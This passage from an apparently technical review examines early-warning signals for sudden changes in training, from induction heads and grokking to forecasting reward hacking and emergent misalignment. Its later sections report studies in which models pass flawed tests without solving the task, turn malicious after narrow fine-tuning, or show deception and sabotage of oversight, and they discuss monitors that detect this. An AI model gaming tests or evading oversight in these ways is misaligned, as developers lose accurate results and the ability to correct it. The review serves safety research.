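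The formula based on training settings also gave dates too early. For Pythia, it predicts that induction heads start to form at about step 390 (0.82 billion tokens), but they had barely begun to by 1.07 billion. Aoyama and colleagues left OLMo out of their study because they expected its heads to have formed before the first available checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens. Howe found that OLMo-1 still lacked the full ability at 8 billion. The two studies used different criteria, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

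### Dong's precursor clock

Dong measured a similar ratio directly in public models. Dong dated the precursor to when the best previous-token head reached a score of 0.5, and the circuit to when the best induction head did. In five Pythia models, the circuit's date was 1.241 times the precursor's. Dong then used the same ratio to predict the circuit's date in six other Pythia models. The median error was 5.0%, and all six predictions were within 25% of the measured date. In OLMo-1B, the ratio was 1.244.

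To check that the choice of head mattered, Dong made the same kind of prediction from 200 random heads. Those predictions had an error of 42.5%, compared with 8.7% for the previous-token head in that test.

A harder baseline to beat would be a single predicted date for every Pythia model, chosen without examining any head. It might have done nearly as well, because five of the six held-out models were versions of Pythia trained on data with duplicates removed, and Howe's measurements show that such versions gain induction at about the same time as the originals.

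The 5% figure also overstates how precisely anyone could have forecast the date during training. Dong reports that a more complex skill appeared at around step 3,900 in the larger models, about five times as late as induction. That puts induction at roughly step 780 and the precursor at roughly step 630. Pythia's checkpoints are at steps 512 and 1,000, so both dates fall between them, and Dong had to interpolate. Interpolating the precursor's date requires the checkpoint at step 1,000, and by then the induction circuit has formed.

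Another version of the clock avoids this problem by using a single attention score from step 512, before the induction ability appears. Its median error was 12.8%, and again all six predictions were within 25%. If induction arrives near step 780, this gives about 270 steps of warning.

Dong derives the ratio from the nucleation account of circuit formation. If each extra part multiplies the average wait by the same factor, then

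ratio = e^(β(K − 1))

where K is the number of parts and β is the cost of each one. For the induction circuit K is 2, so a ratio of 1.241 gives β = 0.22. Dong compared this with a circuit that works out which person a sentence refers to, as in "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Removing heads one at a time suggested that this circuit has four parts. The formula then gives a ratio of 1.9, close to the measured 2.1. This is a promising sign that the clock could extend to other circuits, but Dong made the comparison after the fact, and two circuits are too few to establish a law.

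### When the part arrives but the whole does not follow

A circuit needs more than a precursor to form. Dong trained a 70-million-parameter Pythia model on plain text for a while, then added repeated passages to the data to teach it induction.

| Steps on plain text first | Further steps until induction formed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 506 |
| 600 | 1,108 |
| 1,200 | 1,115 |
| 3,600 | Did not form within 4,400 |

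The previous-token head kept getting stronger during the training on plain text, yet induction took longer to form and eventually did not form at all. Predicting when induction would form from this head alone would therefore have failed. Dong attributes the delay to the other heads, which had become committed to different tasks. Resetting only the weights that determine where heads attend restored the ability to learn induction in all six models tested. The loss on held-out text fell smoothly from 5.46 to 1.63, with no sign of the problem.

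Complex skills are harder to date from their parts. Dong also tracked whether Pythia models could learn a new labelling rule from a few examples in the prompt. This skill appeared at around step 3,900 in the models with 410 million and 1 billion weights, and at about step 12,400 in the model with 160 million. The 70-million-weight model formed induction heads early on but still lacked the skill when training ended at step 143,000. The delay between induction and this skill therefore depends heavily on model size, and a small model may never learn the skill.

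The successful forecasts all concern induction, the best understood circuit in language models. Arrival times in the 30 original runs differed by a factor of only 1.31, so Howe was ranking runs that were already similar. In separate grokking experiments, thresholds that Howe fitted on arithmetic did not work on images, and those fitted on images did not work on arithmetic. A company training a frontier model usually has only one full-scale run, so it would have to calibrate any rule on smaller models and hope that the ratio carries over.

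The greatest obstacle is that researchers have to know the precursor beforehand. They identified the previous-token head by analyzing models that could already do induction, and Nanda and colleagues needed extensive manual work to understand a one-layer network that adds two numbers. For most abilities that would worry a developer, no precursor is known. The approach is therefore best suited to abilities that an earlier model has acquired, because researchers can study the finished circuit and watch for its parts in the next training run.

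## How often do alarms sound when no circuit is coming?

One part of a circuit can form without the rest ever following, so an alarm can sound when no complete circuit is coming. To measure how often this happens, researchers need negative runs, in which the ability never appears, and most studies have few or none. In the SCAN and Dyck experiments, for example, 27 of Xu's 29 networks grokked. The run-by-run results cover only those 27, so they do not show whether the alarm sounded in the other two.

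An indicator that gives early warning can still raise false alarms, as the geometric measures showed. Ecologists had the same problem when they tested indicators mainly on systems that had already passed a tipping point.

In Xu's modular arithmetic experiments, the commutator defect rose to at least 513 times its early level in every run that grokked, and to at most 47 times that level in the few runs that did not. An alarm set at 100 times would have separated the two groups perfectly. But Xu points out that the gap is visible only in hindsight, because the two groups' curves overlap early in training. Raising the threshold would remove the false alarms, but it would also shorten or eliminate the warning.

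### Why did the ability not appear?

Howe distinguishes three reasons why a run may lack an ability:

- Training stopped too early. The ability would have appeared with more steps, so an alarm may have been correct even though nothing followed.
- The network is structurally blocked. It has learned something that prevents the ability from appearing, although it may show many signs of progress.
- The researcher built the run so that the ability could not form, by removing the data that teaches it or by using an unsuitable architecture.

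We can be sure an alarm is false only if the run was deliberately built so that the circuit would not form. Howe first built 15 such runs for the induction circuit. In ten, the networks trained on the usual artificial language with all repeated passages removed, so there was nothing for an induction head to learn. The other five used single-layer networks, which cannot form induction heads.

The definition of the event also matters. Howe originally dated an ability to when its score reached half of the run's own maximum. Under that definition, even a run whose score never exceeded 0.01 would have an arrival date, so no run could count as negative. A late outlier in one Pythia model also distorted the date. Howe therefore switched to a fixed level, which a run may never reach.

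A model can also lose an ability after gaining it. In Pythia-70M, the best induction head's score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. Someone who tested the model only at that point might have counted a correct alarm as false.

### Scoring an alarm on both kinds of run

Howe's scoring rule allows each forecaster one alarm per run. If the ability arrives, an alarm before it scores the lead time, an alarm after it scores zero, and no alarm counts as a miss. In negative runs, where the ability never arrives, any alarm is false. The researcher chooses thresholds on one set of runs, allowing false alarms in at most 5% of the negative ones, and then tests those thresholds on another set.

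Howe reports the lead together with how well the alarm times rank the runs, because either figure can be misleading by itself. The training-loss alarm for induction ranked the runs well but had almost no lead. An alarm that always sounds at step 1 has a long lead but cannot rank the runs, and the cap on false alarms would rule it out.

Each set must contain at least five negative runs, a requirement Howe added after a fit with a single negative run produced a meaningless threshold. Five is still very few. One false alarm in five runs is a 20% rate, so the 5% cap allows none, yet a forecaster with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would pass by luck about a third of the time.

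### What 466 grokking runs ruled out

Howe applied this rule to 466 existing grokking runs on modular arithmetic or images of handwritten digits. In many, the experimenter had intervened, for example by holding the weight norm fixed. The interventions changed the time of grokking by a factor of up to about 100. They also broke the usual link between the weight norm and generalisation, so these runs are a severe test for any alarm that relies on that link.

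A forecaster that combined several measurements did well at first on the digit images. On new random seeds, it had a median lead of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay before generalisation, and raised no false alarms in structurally blocked runs. It also passed a test on fresh runs, with a lead of 18,000 steps. Howe had recorded the predictions for that test in advance.

Howe then fitted the forecaster on ordinary runs only and tested it on runs with interventions, and its median lead fell to zero. It had learned not to sound an alarm at weight norms where ordinary networks never generalise, which had prevented false alarms. The interventions held the norm at such levels, but the networks generalised anyway, so the same rule now suppressed correct alarms.

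An alarm based on the weight norm alone failed in the same way. A content probe, which tracks what the network has learned to represent regardless of the size of its weights, still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps of warning. But it was prone to false alarms when runs that formed no circuit resembled runs that did.

Howe partly fixed this by combining the content probe with a range of weight norms in which generalisation is possible. The range came from earlier experiments on how the weight norm affects grokking, not from fitting the alarm to these runs. This version still gave a lead of 12,400 steps under the interventions and missed no events. The result supports basing alarms on an understanding of the mechanism, but that requires already having that understanding.

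On modular arithmetic, no forecaster met the 5% cap. Some blocked networks had already built the structure needed for the task but still could not generalise, and they showed stronger signs of progress than successful networks did before their transitions. No threshold can fix this. For example, if blocked runs reach a score of 0.8 and successful runs reach only 0.6 before they generalise, any threshold high enough to exclude the blocked runs will also miss the successful ones.

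The most impressive lead in the benchmark was spurious. A probe based on the spectrum of the network's internal activity, which needed no labelled answers, gave 34,200 steps of warning in the first validation. In a confirmation test with rules fixed in advance, it raised alarms in new blocked runs. Howe examined the runs one by one and found that the probe had largely been detecting the intervention. Because the interventions also changed the timing of grokking, detecting an intervention could look like forecasting grokking. Several geometric measures have leads of similar length, but few have been tested in a comparable way.

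### Another alarm, tested on runs that did not grok

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) also counted false alarms in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*. They trained small transformers on modular addition and recorded the log-probability of the right answer on 100 fixed training examples, summarising these values at each step with nineteen percentiles. Within each window of training, they fitted a linear rule for how the percentiles changed over time. The rule's error, called the residual, grows when the network's outputs start to change in a more complicated way.

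Their main alarm sounds when the residual exceeds ten times its baseline in two windows in a row. The table compares it with two simpler rules on the same 17 runs.

| Residual needed for an alarm | Grokking runs caught in advance, out of 5 | False alarms, out of 12 | Median lead in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, once | 5 | 11 | 1,774 |
| 10 times baseline, twice in a row | 4 | 6 | 1,068 |
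| 20 times baseline, once | 2 | 3 | Not reported |

The main alarm sounded in 6 of the 12 runs that did not grok. With so few runs, the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate is 21% to 79%. The median lead of 1,068 steps leaves out an alarm that came too late. Including it lowers the median to 574 steps.

Wang and colleagues report an area under the ROC curve of 0.93 for the same runs. This measures only how well whole runs are ranked, regardless of whether an alarm comes in time. A curve drawn through the three rules in the table has an area of only about 0.66.

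Some of the six networks counted as false alarms might have grokked if training had continued past step 6,000. The networks that grokked before then had a weight decay of 1, and the others had 0.5 or less. At a weight decay of 1, grokking came at about step 3,400 on average. Yang found in other grokking experiments that halving the weight decay made the wait 2.3 times as long. If the same is true here, networks at 0.5 would have needed about 7,800 steps. A developer could also have separated the two groups by weight decay alone, without any alarm.

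The result also depended heavily on the random seeds. On another set of 16 runs, five of which grokked, the main alarm never sounded, so its false-alarm rate was zero but it missed all five grokking runs.

### A language that fools the alarm

Howe's alarm for induction, which sounds when a previous-token head forms, initially looked much more reliable. It gave no false alarms in the ten runs without repeated passages, because the head's score never rose above 0.061 and the alarm level was 0.10. This surprised Howe, who had expected the head to form anyway.

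The alarm stayed silent because the artificial language in these runs did not favor forming the head. Apart from the repeated passages, each token depended only on the one immediately before it. A network predicting the next token already has that information at its current position, so looking one position further back does not improve its prediction.

Ordinary text gives a model a reason to form a previous-token head. For example, the likely next word after "of" depends on whether "because" or "cup" came before it. Howe therefore designed a trap language in which the next token depends on both the current token and the one before it, so a previous-token head is useful even if nothing ever repeats.

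Finding a suitable language took three attempts. In the first, the additional pattern was too hard to learn, so the head again had no use. In the second, the network had so much else to learn that induction did not form before training ended.

In the final version, Howe trained ten networks that could not acquire induction. The previous-token alarm sounded in all ten, between steps 650 and 4,400. This alarm had a perfect record in one language but was useless in another, because the part it detects had a second use there.

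Howe had already specified a stricter alarm, which sounds only if the head appears at the same evaluation as a small improvement in the model's predictions when a passage repeats. This alarm sounded in none of the ten blocked runs. In ten runs where induction did form, it sounded 1,525 to 2,100 steps beforehand, with a median of 1,900, and ranked the runs perfectly.

Neither signal was enough by itself. The behavioural sign alone briefly set off premature alarms in two of the ten runs that later acquired induction. Combining the signals works because they fail for different reasons. A previous-token head can form to track local context, and a slight gain from repetition can be temporary, but the two are less likely to give false alarms at the same time. However, the combined alarm can sound only once the ability has begun to appear, so developers need a test sensitive enough to detect its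 first trace.

The trap may also occur outside artificial languages. In Dong's experiment with plain text, the previous-token head kept growing stronger in a model that then failed to learn induction in the time allowed.

### What can zero false alarms prove?

Across all its tests in both languages, the appropriate version of Howe's alarm gave no false alarms in 33 deliberately built negative runs. Howe calls the false-alarm rate "certified", but zero alarms do not mean that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no alarms in n independent runs is (1 − f)^n. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

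f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Negative runs without an alarm | Highest plausible false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 33 | 8.7% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Howe's 33 runs are therefore consistent with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 9%, above the 5% cap in the scoring rule. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 runs without a false alarm. As the earlier base-rate calculation showed, most alarms could be false even at a 5% rate if the ability is rare.

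The total of 33 also mixes easy cases with hard ones. A one-layer network that cannot form the circuit is a much weaker test than a network in the trap language, where the previous-token head has another use. The trap language alone gave zero false alarms in ten runs, which allows a true rate of up to 26%. This is still a clear improvement over the simple alarm, whose ten false alarms in ten runs imply a true rate of at least 74% by the same calculation.

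These limits apply only to new runs that resemble the ones tested. No number of negative runs in Howe's first language would have revealed the problem that appeared in the second.

### Longer runs and more alarms

A false-alarm rate per run means little without the length of the run. The roughness rule, one of Karlov and Kravatskiy's loss-spike alarms, gave 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 updates, an average of about two per 8,000-update run. At the same rate, a run of a million updates would produce about 244. If that run lasted 100 days, the team would have to investigate more than two false alarms a day.

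If the team wanted at most a 5% chance of any false alarm during the whole run, the false alarm rate would have to be nearly 5,000 times lower. This assumes that false alarms occur independently at a constant rate, in which case a 5% chance corresponds to an average of about 0.05 false alarms per run.

Not every alarm scales this way. The roughness rule reacts to short-term fluctuations, which continue throughout training. A previous-token head forms once and usually stays, so an alarm based on it may sound early in a run or not at all. But in a longer run on more varied data, there are also more reasons for the head to form. Howe's small models gained induction within a few thousand steps, so we can't tell from them how the alarm would behave over a million.

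Watching several statistics at once can produce more false alarms. Karlov and Kravatskiy tested 21 statistics on the same runs, and each gave between 1.59 and 3.40 false alarms per 10,000 updates. Someone watching all 21 would get about 50 per 10,000 updates if the false alarms never coincided, and 3.40 if they coincided as much as possible. The thresholds were set to allow at most two per 10,000, but 18 of the 21 statistics exceeded that limit on the new runs where these rates were measured. Thresholds tend to perform better on the data used to choose them.

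A developer worried about 20 different abilities would need at least 20 alarms. If each had a 5% chance of a false alarm per run, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm per run would be 64%. To reduce that to 5%, each alarm would need a false alarm rate of about 0.26%. Demonstrating such a low rate would take nearly 1,200 runs in which no circuit forms and no alarm sounds, and each ability would need its own set of runs.

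Requiring two signals to agree reduces false alarms but increases misses. Take two independent signals that each catch 90% of transitions and have a 5% false-alarm rate:

| Alarm sounds when | Transitions caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Either signal appears | 99% | 9.75% |
| Both signals appear | 81% | 0.25% |

The result in the second row depends on the two measures being independent. Adding a behavioural test helped because it measured something other than previous-token attention. Two measures of that attention would both have risen in the trap language, so requiring them to agree would have prevented few false alarms, if any.

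Responding automatically to an alarm may also do harm. Wang and colleagues halved the learning rate whenever their alarm sounded. This prevented grokking in one of ten runs and did not reliably speed it up in the others. Halving the rate at a fixed or random step did not prevent grokking in any run. One failure in ten is weak evidence of harm, but the experiment gives no reason to let an alarm control training.

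### When the training recipe changes

A threshold can also fail when the signal's usual size changes. In Xu's modular arithmetic experiments, the commutator defect reached about 10,000 at low learning rates but peaked at only 20 to 60 at high ones. Xu's alarm requires a defect above 20, which is easy to pass at a low learning rate and barely within reach at a high one, even though the same four operations grokked at every rate Xu tried.

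Whether a rise or a fall in a statistic should trigger an alarm may even differ between networks. On a small image classifier, Karlov and Kravatskiy used a fall in MG, their estimate of dimension, to detect deliberate changes to training. They detected 27 of 28, with no false alarms in 16 comparison records. For networks trained on handwritten digits, they fitted a rule that used a rise in MG instead. Applied unchanged across ten training settings, that rule detected only 26 of 87 changes and gave false alarms in 10 of 58 comparison records.

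A simpler statistic, the detrended standard deviation relative to the mean, detected 85 of the 87 and gave nine false alarms. Thresholds can therefore transfer between settings. But the same statistic had given many false alarms on the first image classifier, so success in one set of experiments was a poor guide to results in the other.

Changing the training recipe can make an alarm sound too often or too rarely, and the second problem is harder to notice. A team that gets false alarms every day will soon distrust the system. If the alarm goes silent, as Howe's combined grokking forecaster did, the team may take the silence as evidence that no circuit is coming.

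Howe recommends retesting an alarm on new negative runs after any change that could alter the pace of training. This is practical for two-layer transformers, since Howe ran all the experiments on a single consumer graphics card. For a full-size model, the negative runs would have to use much smaller models, and moving from those to the full-size one is itself a change that could alter the pace of training.

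## Could such signals warn of reward hacking or misalignment?

Researchers study induction and modular addition because these abilities are easy to measure. Developers would benefit more from a warning of reward hacking or emergent misalignment, two kinds of bad behaviour that training can produce by accident.

In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the developer intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the tests that check the model's code.

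Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small, specialised set of examples. If those examples are bad in one narrow way, the model can start to behave badly in general, which is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and from reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers.

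Reward hacking and misalignment can both occur without a new circuit. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, some of them malicious, and that fine-tuning on bad advice makes the malicious ones more active. If they are right, a monitor may need to measure how active an existing mechanism has become, rather than look for a new one forming.

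### A spike in the gradient norm?

Fine-tuning often leaves the original weights fixed and trains only a small add-on, an adapter. Turner and colleagues (2025) used a minimal adapter that can push the network's activity in only one direction. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes the model in that work as switching sharply from aligned to misaligned, and says the switch showed up as a spike in the gradient norm and an abrupt turn in the adapter's weights.

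The two-weight network from the section on theory gives an idea of how much notice such a spike could provide. With both weights equal to u and a target of 1, the gradient norm is

√2 × u(1 − u²)

This peaks at u = 0.58, about 6.6 units of time into the run. By then the loss has already fallen from 0.5 to 0.22, more than half of its total drop. The norm starts rising much earlier, but minibatch noise could hide the early part of the rise in a real run. In this example, the peak therefore indicates a fall in loss that is already under way. It could still give early warning of a behaviour that changes later than the loss, and alignment may be one. According to a later paper by Schreiber and Goldstein, Arnold and Lörch (2025) found that alignment deteriorated last during fine-tuning, after changes in style and persona had peaked.

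Rao and colleagues looked for both signs in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, while fine-tuning it alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The gradient norm had no clear spike within a phase except one near step 200, which they considered spurious. But it jumped each time they switched between the two kinds of advice, so an alarm based on it could go off whenever a developer changes the training mix.

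To measure turns, they compared the adapter's weights v at step t with those five steps earlier and later:

turn at t = cosine of the angle between v(t−5) − v(t) and v(t+5) − v(t)

A value of −1 means the weights are moving in a straight line, 0 means they are turning at a right angle, and 1 means they are completely reversing direction. This measure also spiked near step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not match the rise in misalignment. In later phases the measure rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

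This is evidence against both signals, but it is not a clear failure to replicate. Rao and colleagues tested one base model, and they compared turns measured in runs with the minimal adapter to misalignment rates from runs with a larger adapter.

Rao and colleagues also found that the event itself can be an artefact. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model so firmly that another round of risky advice had no effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

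### Stopping before misalignment appears

If misalignment appears only after a model has learned the narrow task, a developer can avoid it by stopping training early. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested this on 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They fine-tuned each on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. At each checkpoint, the models completed each of 240 sentences three times, and another model scored the completions for alignment.

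Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both random seeds, and three more with one seed. For these seven runs, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure-code model was not significantly worse aligned than its secure-code counterpart.

| Model | Last safe step, out of 40 | Share of the task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 93% |
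| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task by the last safe checkpoint. In five of the seven cases, stopping there avoided detectable misalignment and kept at least 90% of what the model would have learned.

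Early stopping worked here without any early warning. The researchers relied on behavioural tests, which can identify the last safe checkpoint only after the next one fails. This delay hardly matters in a run of 40 steps, because the developer can go back to the previous checkpoint and lose only a few minutes or hours of training. The tests have to be sensitive enough, since finding no significant difference does not prove that a checkpoint is safe.

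A rule to stop training at 90% of task progress would have worked in the same five cases and come too late in the other two. It would have failed completely on another data set. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, on average after 38.6% of the progress, and none could reach 90% without becoming misaligned. They attribute the difference to the subject matter, because reckless medical advice is close to what the alignment test measures and insecure code is not.

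That may explain why Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, saw a more gradual change. They fine-tuned models on several kinds of narrow data, including risky financial advice, and in most cases misalignment increased steadily as the training loss fell. On the financial data they tried several learning-rate schedules, and none produced a model that learned the advice equally well but stayed much better aligned. With data like these, there is no separate late event to forecast, and the training loss is already a reasonable guide to misalignment.

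Zhang and colleagues could also partly predict, before fine-tuning began, how badly the fine-tuned model would answer each question. Their predictions, based on the original model's internal response to the question, explained 20–50% of the variation between questions. Developers could use this to choose which questions to test most often, but it doesn't predict when the bad answers will start.

### A feature that rises while the tests still find nothing

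Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that became more active in misaligned versions of GPT-4o. One feature, which they called the toxic persona, responded mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it in the original model caused misalignment, and suppressing it in misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

They then fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples, varying the share that were bad. With 5% bad examples, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active, but the misalignment score was zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and at 75% for code. Wang and colleagues propose using such features in an early-warning system.

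The experiment compares finished models trained on different data mixtures, so it does not show that the feature becomes more active before misalignment appears within a run. The models trained on 5% bad data never became misaligned by the test, so an alarm in those runs would count as false under the scoring rules in the previous section. But the test may have been too narrow. In a model trained to hack rewards on coding problems, the feature was also more active and the main misalignment score was again zero, yet other tests found more deception and sabotage of oversight.

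There is good evidence that internal directions of this kind help cause misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a small set of directions that exist in the model before fine-tuning. Removing activity along them throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and the answers became more coherent. The directions overlapped with one that represents the model's normal role as an assistant, but removing only the part that didn't overlap also cut the rate to zero.

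A cause that researchers can measure from the first training step is promising to monitor, but it may not give much warning. The trait-space alarm described in the opening section also tracked internal directions, and its median lead time was zero.

### Does a model understand a loophole before exploiting it?

The most detailed evidence on reward hacking comes from Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (PRIME). They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems and rewarded it for passing an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. They used a complete set of tests, which did not affect the reward, to check whether each program worked. They counted an attempt as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and less than 0.1 on the complete ones.

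At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model the same programs and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether it would pass a limited set of tests, and, if it could pass them without solving the problem, how. Two other models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of known hacks for which all three answers scored at least 4. Because the programs stayed the same, a rising score reflected a change in the model.

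The three abilities appeared in order, all before the model was hacking regularly:

| Event | Step, from answers or behaviour | Step, from internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Judges whether a program is correct | 27 | 22 |
| Predicts whether the tests will accept it | 47 | 43 |
| Explains the loophole | 103 | 96 |
| Hacks in at least 25% of attempts, twice in a row | 164 | – |

The internal measurements seem to give the earliest warning, but only in hindsight. Beigi and colleagues found the directions that represent each ability by using the checkpoint at step 200, when hacking was already common. To get a warning during training, a developer would have to take the directions from an earlier run and hope they still applied.

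The answers to direct questions don't have this problem. The combined score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before regular hacking began. Beigi and colleagues chose 0.35 to describe the curve and did not test it as an alarm on new runs, although they report the same order of events at nearby levels. The model's written reasoning was less informative, since it lacked about a third of the understanding of loopholes that direct questions brought out.

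### Forecasts beyond the current hack rate

A developer can already count hacks, so the score is useful only if it adds something. Beigi and colleagues sorted 200 checkpoints from before the onset of regular hacking by their current hack rate and their PRIME score, then looked at the hack rate 20 steps later:

| Hack rate now | Later rate, low score | Later rate, middle score | Later rate, high score |
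|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5–15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

Among models with the same current hack rate, those with higher scores hacked more later. A model that rarely hacked but had a high score later hacked more than one that already hacked in 15–30% of attempts but had a low score.

The difference is large, but it may only reflect how long the model had trained. The score and the hack rate both rise during training, so among checkpoints with the same hack rate, those with higher scores may just come from later in the run. Beigi and colleagues did not check whether the score predicts hacking better than the step number does, or state how many separate runs the 200 checkpoints came from. Howe tested the previous-token head more strictly in this respect, by checking whether the signal could tell apart runs with identical settings.

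An intervention gives some evidence that the connection is more than a shared trend. When Beigi and colleagues removed the three internal directions from the trained model, its hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while its accuracy on coding questions without a flawed test fell only from 61% to 59%. Removing random directions had less effect. But removing the three directions also increased ordinary failures, so they are not specific to hacking.

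### An alarm that stays on

Beigi and colleagues also copied the model at step 180, when it was hacking in about 40% of attempts, and continued training the copies with different rewards.

| Reward from step 180 | PRIME score at the end | Effect on hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Same flawed tests | 0.78 | Rose towards 65% |
| Complete tests | 0.71 | Fell to 3% |
| Random numbers | About 0.15 | Fell to 4–7% |

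With the complete tests, the model almost stopped hacking, but its score hardly moved. An alarm set at 0.35 would have stayed on throughout, and someone counting hacks would have called it a false alarm. Yet when the researchers brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps, regular hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The score seems to measure whether a model is ready to exploit a loophole, and whether it does so depends on the reward.

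This makes the score useful for deciding whether a model is safe to train in a new environment, but less useful for predicting a date. The false-alarm rate is also unknown, because the copies had all learned to hack before the reward changed. They can't show whether the score would rise in a model trained on sound tests from the start. Practice at programming might by itself make a model better at explaining how a bad program could pass a weak test.

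Model size and type also affect the score. A 1.5-billion-weight model ended with a score of 0.10 and hacked in 8% of attempts, so the alarm would correctly not have gone off. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest score in the comparison, 0.82, but it hacked in only 48% of attempts, less often than the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, which scored 0.78. A score that predicts frequent hacking in one model family may therefore not predict it in another.

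The score may be informative about more than coding. Across checkpoints, it explained 77% of the variation in how often the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and it rose about 45 steps before the rate of those answers did. But both quantities increased over the same run, so the 77% figure is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Forecasting the onset before training starts

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) predict the onset of reward hacking before a training run begins, without looking inside the model. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks. To make these predictions, they collected 325 reinforcement-learning runs on programming problems, covering 33 combinations of settings and more than 19 million attempts.

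The simulator stores three probabilities for each training problem: that the model's next attempt will be correct, a hack, or neither. At each simulated step, it samples attempts from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities for every problem, because a successful hack on one problem makes hacks on others more likely. The update rules are fitted to real training runs. Repeating the simulation 100 times gives a range of times when hacking could begin.

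The adjustments apply to log-odds, which helps explain why hacking can seem to appear suddenly. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose hacks start at 1% of attempts and every step adds 0.1 to their log-odds. Their share reaches 2.7% after 10 steps, 9% after 23 and 50% after 46. The log-odds rise at a constant rate, so anyone who could measure them early could extrapolate the rise. In the real simulator, the size of each adjustment depends on which attempts come up by chance.

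Chance matters most at the beginning, when hacks are rare. If 1% of attempts are hacks, a batch of 16 attempts at a problem has a 15% chance of containing at least one, and a batch of 64 has a 47% chance. Consistent with this, Deng and colleagues found that onset came earlier with more attempts per problem. The initial hack rate alone predicted the time of onset poorly, and some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach onset.

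For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-weight model, then used it to predict the median onset for a 4-billion-weight model under eight combinations of settings. They compared this with a method that takes more compute, which was to train the larger model five times and use the median onset of those runs.

| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
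| Average error in median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation across settings | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Error score for the early end of the range | 0.079 | 0.083 |

Surprisingly, SimHack, a simulator fitted to a much smaller model, did better than real runs of the target model. This is partly because the median of five runs is a noisy estimate, whereas SimHack can average over 100 simulations. A cautious developer would care most about the early end of the range, the date by which a fifth of runs would reach onset, but SimHack was hardly better at estimating that date.

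Both methods had an error of exactly zero for one combination of settings, which had a low learning rate. Deng and colleagues assign the last training step to runs that never reach onset, so these runs probably never did. The simulator apparently predicted correctly that hacking would not take over in these runs, but the scoring does not count false alarms as such. Without that combination, SimHack's average error is 12.9%.

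The forecasts were accurate enough to help delay hacking. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four new orders in which to present the training problems. In real runs, hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, and the models solved slightly more problems legitimately before then. Presenting easy problems first, a common practice, made hacking start earlier.

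SimHack was accurate in a narrow setting, where the small and large models trained on the same problems with the same loophole and the researchers already had a program that recognised the hacks. Like the formula for predicting when induction heads form, it gives the same forecast for every run with the same settings. Researchers could in principle use an internal signal such as the PRIME score to update that forecast during a run, but the two studies used different tasks and models, so it is unclear how much this would help.

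### Detectors built before the behaviour appears

Both approaches need examples of hacking to learn from. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, got their examples from a different model than the one they wanted to monitor. That model wrote samples of reward hacking and of honest problem-solving, which they ran through GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that hardly ever hacked. They trained a monitor on GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity and then left the monitor unchanged.

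After 360 steps of reinforcement learning, GPT-OSS-20B hacked often. Among 553 of its responses, the monitor flagged every hacked one and 14 others, ten of which contained reasoning about an exploit. This is detection rather than early warning, since the model had to start hacking before the monitor could find anything. But a developer who expects a certain type of hack can have a detector ready in advance.

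*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) uses "early" to mean while the model is still writing its answer. Its monitor can flag a hack at that point, before a user sees anything. That could stop a bad response, but it doesn't predict what the model will learn later in training.

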